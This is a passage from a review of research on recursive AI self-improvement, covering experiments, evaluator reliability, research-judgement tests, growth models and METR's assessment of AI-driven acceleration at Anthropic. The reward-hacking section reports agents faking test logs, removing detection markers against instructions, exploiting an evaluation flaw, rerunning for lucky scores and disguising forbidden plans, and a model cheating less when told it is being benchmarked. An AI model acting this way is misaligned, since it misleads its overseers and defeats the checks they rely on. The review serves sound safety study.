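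Six AI systems, in 29 configurations, averaged 0.166. The best, based on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable model. The scale makes the averages look lower than they should, because a perfect score on one project would require a model to predict ordinary text without any uncertainty, but this doesn't affect the number of failures.

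A language model then classified what 263 of the submissions had changed. In 141 of them, the agent left the learning method alone and adjusted things such as the length of training, the learning rate or which saved version of the model to use. The other 122 changed the learning method, defined broadly to include the error that training is meant to reduce, the feedback, the rule for updating the weights, and the data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Part of this difference may reflect the agents' ability, because the stronger ones changed the learning method more often.

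The averages understate how readily agents change the learning method. They did so in 8% of submissions with the least reasoning effort and in 64% with the most. But the methods they switched to were not necessarily new. On a puzzle task, several agents earned a perfect score by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated large numbers of puzzles, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model on those. This was sensible, but it works only where a program can already find the best move. Epoch AI's test also suggests that agents still find it difficult to invent new general methods.

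### Whether the improved system is a better improver

These experiments show that programs can make lasting improvements to themselves. To count as recursive, the improvements must also make the system better at making improvements with the same amount of compute. A rising score is not enough to show this. For example, AIDE²'s grade went up seven times while the agent proposing the changes stayed the same.

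In a survey of robot learning, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) found no robot study that had separated the gains due to recursion from other gains. Several of the software experiments cannot show whether recursion produced gains either. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch never changed the system that made the proposals, and in Fan and colleagues' experiment an edited model never wrote another edit. In SelfWrite, edited models wrote the later edits, but Zhang and Li did not compare them with the original model in the same role, so the original might have found the same edits or better ones.

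The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers compared agents that changed themselves with a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. Scores rose less in that version, which suggests that recursion helps, at least in programming, where fixing other people's code and editing an agent take much the same skill. But the two versions may have used different amounts of compute over the same number of rounds, because an improved agent may do more work on each change. In Hyperagents, a later system from some of the same researchers, the agent can also rewrite the code that creates new agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that some of the changes Hyperagents made, such as better memory storage, helped in later runs and on other tasks.

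The MetaRSI-v1 comparison also favoured the revised improver, but showed no acceleration. Srikanth and colleagues designed the most direct test, which they called the ignition test. They put the research agent that AIDE² had discovered halfway through its run in charge of the outer loop, and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same job. Both started by editing the same research agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The final grades were almost identical. The discovered agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the engineers' agent in about 40, so the discovered agent may have been the faster improver, but three runs are too few to tell. The test does suggest that the discovered agent was not much worse at the job, even though nobody had selected it for that.

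Surveys reach similar conclusions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has established reliable acceleration. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) sets out four stages, from lasting change to controlled open-ended improvement, and finds too little public evidence for the third, in which each version is better at improving itself than the last. Almost all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed study improvement against a fixed outside standard, and few of the systems could change that standard.

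A larger version of the ignition test could settle the point. Experimenters would need three improvers: an original, a second made by the original, and a third made by the second. Each would start from the same system, with the same language model and the same compute, and experimenters would measure its progress on hidden tasks of an unfamiliar kind. If the third consistently beat the second and the second beat the original, the improvement would be recursive. If they tied over many runs, the loop would be producing better agents but not better improvers. The compute used to make each improver also matters. If the second one took 100 units to produce and saves 5 units on every later improvement, it makes up for the compute spent on it only after 20 improvements.

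Such a test would need far more than three runs. If the final grades of identical improvers varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01, the experimenters would need about 16 runs of each of two improvers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 between them. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 63 runs of each. At the pace of AIDE²'s main run, 50 steps take about four days. Srikanth and colleagues stopped at three runs each because they considered more too expensive.

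## Whether a system can tell that a change is an improvement

In every experiment with self-editing programs, people chose how to score the programs, so no system had to decide what counted as better. To improve itself without people, AI software would need to recognise good changes. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that every kind of self-improvement depended on how reliable its evaluator was.

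A system can get worse even if its evaluator is right about 90% of changes. Suppose one in twenty proposed changes is an improvement, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 45 good changes and 95 bad ones. If each good change adds one point to the system's true performance and each bad one subtracts half a point, the system ends up 2.5 points worse after 140 changes that the evaluator judged to be improvements. If the evaluator accepts only 1% of the bad changes, the system gains about 40 points from the same proposals.

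### Kinds of evaluator

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. They observe that self-improvement has worked best with the evaluators near the top.

| Evaluator | What it checks | How a bad change can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every step of a proof is valid | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
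| Program tests | The program's output for chosen inputs | The fault affects only inputs that nobody tried |
| Benchmark score | Average performance on a sample of tasks | The system was lucky or had seen the answers |
| Model judge | Whatever the judging model notices | The judge makes the same mistake as the system |
| People | Whatever the reviewers can recognise, including a badly chosen goal | The reviewers are hurried, or the work is beyond them |

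The most reliable evaluation methods apply to the fewest changes. A system may be able to prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, but nobody knows how to prove that a new training method will make a model better at law. To test whether it does, developers rely on benchmarks, other models or lawyers.

### Reward hacking by self-editing systems

A system that can edit its own code may also be able to interfere with how its changes are checked. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote false logs showing that a program had passed tests they had never run. They later read the logs and carried on as if the code worked. The experimenters then asked the system to fix this fault, and scored each new version with a detector that relied on special markers in its logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them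 alone.

False speed-ups are another common form of reward hacking, because code can run faster by skipping a calculation. In February 2025 Sakana AI, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers, announced that a different system, the AI CUDA Engineer, had made chip code 10 to 100 times faster. Outside researchers found that some of this code was slower than the original. The company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases.

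Hidden tests help against both cheating and luck, and AIDE² used them to reject rewrites that had improved only the visible score. But a hidden test becomes less reliable each time experimenters use it to choose between versions, because the version they choose may just happen to suit that test.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner dealt with this by using several layers of tests. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of small open models. For each behaviour, they tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The experimenters used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method in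 simulated conversations that had played no part in the choice.

For all ten behaviours, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When an agent worked towards only one benchmark, its gains did not carry over to other tests. A trick that suits one benchmark is less likely to work on several different ones.

A monitor also searched the agents' records for cheating and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent had run the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none was among the methods the experimenters reported. The monitor may have missed some cheating, although Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents were not trying very hard to hide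 it.

Future systems may be harder to catch cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had an easy way to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. If the effect is general, a low rate of cheating in tests will be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

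### What checking costs

Checking whether an agent has improved can take more compute than the tasks themselves. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared six methods on a series of 194 programming and command-line tasks. Five of the methods let the agent learn from earlier tasks. In the three that tested their proposed changes, testing used 75% to 94% of the tokens that went to self-improvement rather than to the tasks. On one set of 89 tasks, the EvoSkill method used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had and 182 million to do the tasks.

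In a much simpler method, the agent looked at its failures after every four tasks and revised a short note to itself, which it then used without testing the revision. Zhang, Li and Wang tried each method with two models on two sets of tasks. In all four combinations, the agent with the note was at least as accurate as agents using the three methods that tested their changes, and it used about two-thirds fewer tokens on average. Its accuracy was an average of 4.7 percentage points higher than that of an agent that learned nothing.

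The tests may have been too small to be useful. EvoSkill and Meta-Harness, another of the methods, checked changes on only two or four recent tasks. On four tasks, a change that raises the success rate from 50% to 60% will beat the old version only 48% of the time, while a change that makes no difference will appear to beat it 36% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the real improvement, a test would need nearly 400 tasks for each version.

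The study therefore doesn't show that systems can generally do without checks. Unlike a bad note, which can be deleted after the next task, a bad change to training code can waste months of computing. But if small tests are unreliable and large ones need a lot of computing, a system that gets better at proposing changes may still improve slowly because it lacks the computing power to evaluate them.

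### The Löbian obstacle

Proof would avoid the problem of noisy tests, but a system that relies on proof has trouble showing that its successors are safe. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove the action safe from a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, T. The agent wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same policy. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of actions that the agent did not foresee. So it must show that the successor will take only actions that can be proved safe in T, and that any action that can be proved safe in T is in fact safe.

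The agent cannot prove the second part of this argument. Let P be the statement that some action is safe, and let □P mean that T proves P. The agent needs to prove

□P → P

for every action the successor might take. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, if T is rich enough for arithmetic, it can prove this only for statements P that it can already prove outright. The reasoning is as follows.

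1. Suppose that T proves □P → P.
2. Add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true.
3. If T does not prove P, assuming that P is false cannot lead to a contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. Gödel showed that such a system can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The enlarged system must therefore contain a contradiction.
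5. Since assuming that P is false leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

So the agent can trust its successor's judgement only about actions that the agent could already prove safe itself, which removes much of the reason for building a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

One partial answer is for the agent to reason with a stronger system than its successor, such as T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. The agent could then trust a successor that used T alone, but each generation would have to reason with a weaker system than the one before. An agent that started with 100 such axioms, each about the system below it, could approve only 100 generations this way.

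The original agent could instead stay in charge and check the successor's proof before each action. It would accept proofs one at a time, as it does with its own, and would never need to prove that T is right in general. The successor would lose much of its independence and could be slower.

A third answer is to accept high confidence instead of proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually learns to trust its own later judgements. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that a reasoner can have well-founded confidence in its later judgements without proving that they will always be right.

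Existing self-editing programs avoid the obstacle because they accept changes based on tests. People also rely on mathematics without a proof that its axioms are consistent. The obstacle therefore does not prevent self-improvement, but a system that required proof would need some other reason to trust an equally powerful successor before giving it full control.

### Research judgement with a fixed goal

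An evaluator normally judges a change after someone has proposed it. Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing, and Chen and colleagues point out that their ranking of evaluators doesn't cover this choice. AI systems' scores on tests of research judgement depend heavily on how much people decide for them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. The score was the share of the gap recovered, as in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

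The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The agents also had about ten times as much working time as the researchers, if each researcher worked a 40-hour week. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those it sells. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for a method when they have a score to guide them, but the method they find may not work as well elsewhere.

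Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared their agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. Each person could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. Together they submitted 30, covering seven of the ten kinds of bad behaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, however, because the people could not see the results and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

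In another of their tests, agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. A good starting idea evidently matters less when agents can try many methods and measure each one within an hour or so.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on a simulated test of behaviour to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A model can therefore help to improve a more capable one, at least when people have built the test.

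*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated judgement from coding skill. A researcher, who was a person or a model, chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt at one of the eight problems could take up to 40 hours on one chip. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt set the standard.

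Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' scores with 2.3 times less compute on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The final scores came from a hidden test set, and an audit found no reward hacking in the submissions that counted toward the newest models' scores.

By this measure of efficiency, leading models had doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of compute, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that gave quick feedback and were easy to check, so their results apply best to that kind of research.

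### Research judgement with an open direction

Agents do less well when they also have to decide what to investigate. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments. The agents forecast the results and ranked the experiments before any had run. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments. Including the lowest-ranked ones was valuable because researchers seldom learn what their rejected ideas would have produced.

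A panel of models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents' first choice matched the panel's top choice more often than a random pick would, but there was no clear evidence that it was better than picking the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents could evidently come up with good experiments but had trouble telling which were best. Models also judged the value of the results, so their shared mistakes could have affected this finding.

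Anthropic's comparison of models' and researchers' next steps appears more favourable. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course. They showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. They then gave another model the session's outcome and had it compare the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was rated better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

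Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so these figures cannot show that models have better judgement than people. Suppose a person and a model each independently choose a good next step 80% of the time. In the moments when the person chose badly, the model will still choose well 80% of the time and look far better. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments, but it relies on another Claude model as the judge.

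*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers as the standard. The researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferences in those pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

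With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Reducing this uncertainty to 3 points would take about 1,070 pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. The test shows that models do not reliably share these researchers' preferences, but it does not measure whose preferences would lead to better research.

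Later publications offer another way to judge a model's ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from papers available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models often chose the same problems and general methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from models gave the lowest ratings to ideas that appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these proposals were not simply ahead of their time.

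In the most realistic test, agents worked on whole research projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but were not yet public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to write its own paper on each question. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

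The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the necessary engineering and started with hypotheses similar to the original authors', but abandoned good ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent was looking for a way to detect when a model's data had changed. After a few signals failed, it concluded that the model contained no useful signal, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

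The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats without changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these objections do not show that the AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The reviewers knew that the papers came from AI and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also covered only two projects, although a third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, failed in similar ways. More capable models have since appeared. Even so, unlike the other designs, the study tests whether an agent can tell when a line of work has failed, when the evidence is sufficient and when to start again.

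*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) went further and let agents choose their own questions. AI reviewers considered the resulting papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but rated their novelty low. Nobody had checked how closely these reviewers' standards matched those of human reviewers.

Leading laboratories still seem to leave such choices to people. Kanke cites an assessment in which the research group METR examined AI agents inside four of these laboratories and found no evidence that any laboratory relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

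A convincing test would have experienced researchers and AI systems choose from the same pool of unpublished ideas. One team would then carry out every idea, including those nobody chose, so that differences in execution could not affect the comparison. Experts who did not know who had chosen each idea would judge the results, and would check a year later whether other researchers had found them useful. If the AI systems' choices did as well as the researchers', and both did better than the ideas nobody chose, the systems would have shown comparable research judgement. For 200 ideas, model use alone would cost $600,000 at the $3,000 per project that Kirgis and colleagues allowed. That is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the systems tested would be a year out of date by the time the results came in.

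## Whether each improvement makes the next one faster

Even if AI systems had good research judgement, their progress could still slow down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates only if each improvement increases research ability by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Evidence on this from inside AI companies has only recently appeared.

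### A simple growth model

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how little compute it needs to reach a given result, and let L be the amount of research effort. In a model that economists often use for research, S grows at the rate

k × Lᵃ × S⁻ᵇ

where k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52%, and not by 100%, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b is 0.5, doubling the quality of the software cuts the growth rate by 29%, unless effort increases.

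If a laboratory doubles its research effort once, the software's growth rate jumps, then declines as ideas become harder to find. By the time the growth rate returns to its old level, the software has doubled a/b times. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good supplies twice as much effort. L then rises in step with S, and the growth rate is proportional to Sᵃ⁻ᵇ. Each doubling therefore takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. If b is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

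| a | r | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 24 months | 13.9 years |

Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last in the top row and about 7% more in the bottom row. If the top row's trend continued, infinitely many doublings would occur in just under 15 years, which is impossible, so some limit would have to end the trend. But the second doubling takes less than two months longer in the bottom row than in the top, so an observer could watch AI improve itself for two years and be unable to tell which row described it.

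Past data do not settle the value of r either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. In the figures it uses, both roughly triple each year, so r is about 1, on the boundary. Other estimates it lists have efficiency growing 2.5-fold or tenfold a year, which would make r about 0.8 or 2.1 with the same growth in inputs.

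### Thinking and experiments

The model treats research effort as one quantity, but research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments need chips. AI may supply far more thinking but no more chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important, and a laboratory then gets 100 times as much thinking with the same compute.

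| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times |
| 0 | None |

When σ is high, researchers can replace many experiments with careful thought, for example by predicting which ones would fail. When σ is near zero, additional ideas are useless until someone has the chips to test them. Whenever σ is below 1, more thinking can increase the research effort only up to a limit. At 0.5, unlimited thinking could only double it.

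Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of experiments near the scale of a leading model, σ was about zero, meaning that labour could hardly substitute for compute. Experiment size matters because if each experiment needs ten times as much compute, a laboratory with ten times the compute can run no more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu had only limited data on research compute and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

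Companies evidently value experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Some better algorithms may also be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. If algorithm quality then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until the laboratory gets more compute.

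Work that only people can do may also limit how fast research speeds up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software that gets more AI research out of each chip from software that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. If people must do 10% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most ten times as fast. Making the AI cheaper to run does not raise that limit, but halving the human share doubles it. At present, the human share includes much of research judgement.

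### From AI-written code to research output

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller.

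Coding is only part of research, so METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how a researcher's total output would change if they produced eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard model gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times the output.

Total output rises by about the same amount, between 2.75 and 2.91 times, however well code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time to other work, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast to produce that much code. If it is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough.

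The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although this figure was very uncertain. Correcting for this, and assuming that AI speeds up writing important code less than writing unimportant code, reduces Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

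Making researchers more productive speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. On that rule, with the same compute, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research by about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive.

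Faster coding has also created new delays. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck and that staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

### Measuring the pace of progress

Tests of public models show progress getting faster. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In early data the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was about 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software.

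It is unclear how much AI itself has shortened the doubling time, because companies have also bought more chips, hired more people and trained their models on more tasks of this kind. To find out, researchers need data from inside a company.

From August to October 2026, METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

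The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

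METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

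*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Including recent unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend.

Even full access left room for disagreement. In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that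 the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the gain in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

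1. Overall capability depends on software and on training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. A doubled pace is four units, and if compute still contributes one, software must contribute three. Cotra's own range is two to three times the old rate of software progress. This assumes that AI caused the acceleration and that training compute is not growing faster than before.
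2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and that σ is 1. Labour then has to increase by the square of the gain in software progress, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary gain at perhaps ten times.

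The tenfold gain is in speed, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate work. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which fits the estimate, although people have often misjudged how much AI speeds them up.

Squaring an uncertain number makes it much more uncertain. If software and compute used to contribute equally, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that labour increased by between 2.6 and 25 times, even before the third step. The result also depends on σ. If σ were 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double software progress, so the tripling in the first step would be impossible without more compute for experiments. Either thinking can replace experiments more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or something besides AI labour caused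 part of the acceleration.

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times, made only four months earlier, is far below ten. Kwa counted only the help that AI gave with coding, and Anthropic's internal models have improved since then, so both estimates could be right. But then researchers' productivity must have risen remarkably quickly, or AI must be helping them a great deal with work other than coding.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

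AI could double the pace of AI research without each improvement making the next one faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Their condition for continued acceleration is that the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

- The returns to research effort, which they take to be 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms, which they take to be 6.5. An improvement of roughly 15% in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by one point.
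- The response of research effort to capability, which nobody has measured well.

Since r is 1, a 15% improvement in algorithms takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as staff reported in March 2026, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). This rough estimate is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Kwa's figure of 2.5 times would give about 6%. Total research effort would rise even less, since labour is only part of it.

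The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold falls to about 7%. An average since early 2025 can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is strengthening, and mention OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

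Their estimate is compatible with METR's. At a gain of 9% per point, the loop returns about 56% of each improvement. That 56% produces a further 31%, then 18%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. Feedback this strong could eventually more than double the pace of algorithmic progress before it stopped accelerating it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, and adds that compounding can begin before anyone notices faster progress. The time it takes to build each new AI model also limits how fast gains compound. If each small gain leads to a gain 1.2 times as large in the next AI model, its effect can grow by at most 20% per development cycle, however much research the laboratory does in between.

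Progress may also compound across several companies even if it would not within any one of them. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that laboratory and, through published work and shared tools, one 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but together they turn each gain into further gains totalling 1.1 times its size, so their joint progress compounds.

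In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, because models are better at it than he had thought and are improving faster, but he has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately. METR's finding counts against the view that a shortage of compute already prevents extra labour from helping much, and so against a σ of zero. The shortage could still become serious later, when AI labour has grown much further relative to the supply of chips.

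Acceleration could also be temporary if AI speeds up only some parts of model development. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the compute. Making one 100 times as efficient cuts the total by slightly less than half, and further improvements to it barely reduce the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making code run faster, so progress could come in spurts. Self-sustaining progress on such tasks might also do little to improve an AI's abilities in the wider economy.

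But the calculation leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next ones. This wider loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop could not, but it would be slower because companies have to build factories, data centres and power supplies.

### Forecasts

METR's assessment strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top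 experts at virtually every task before 2028.

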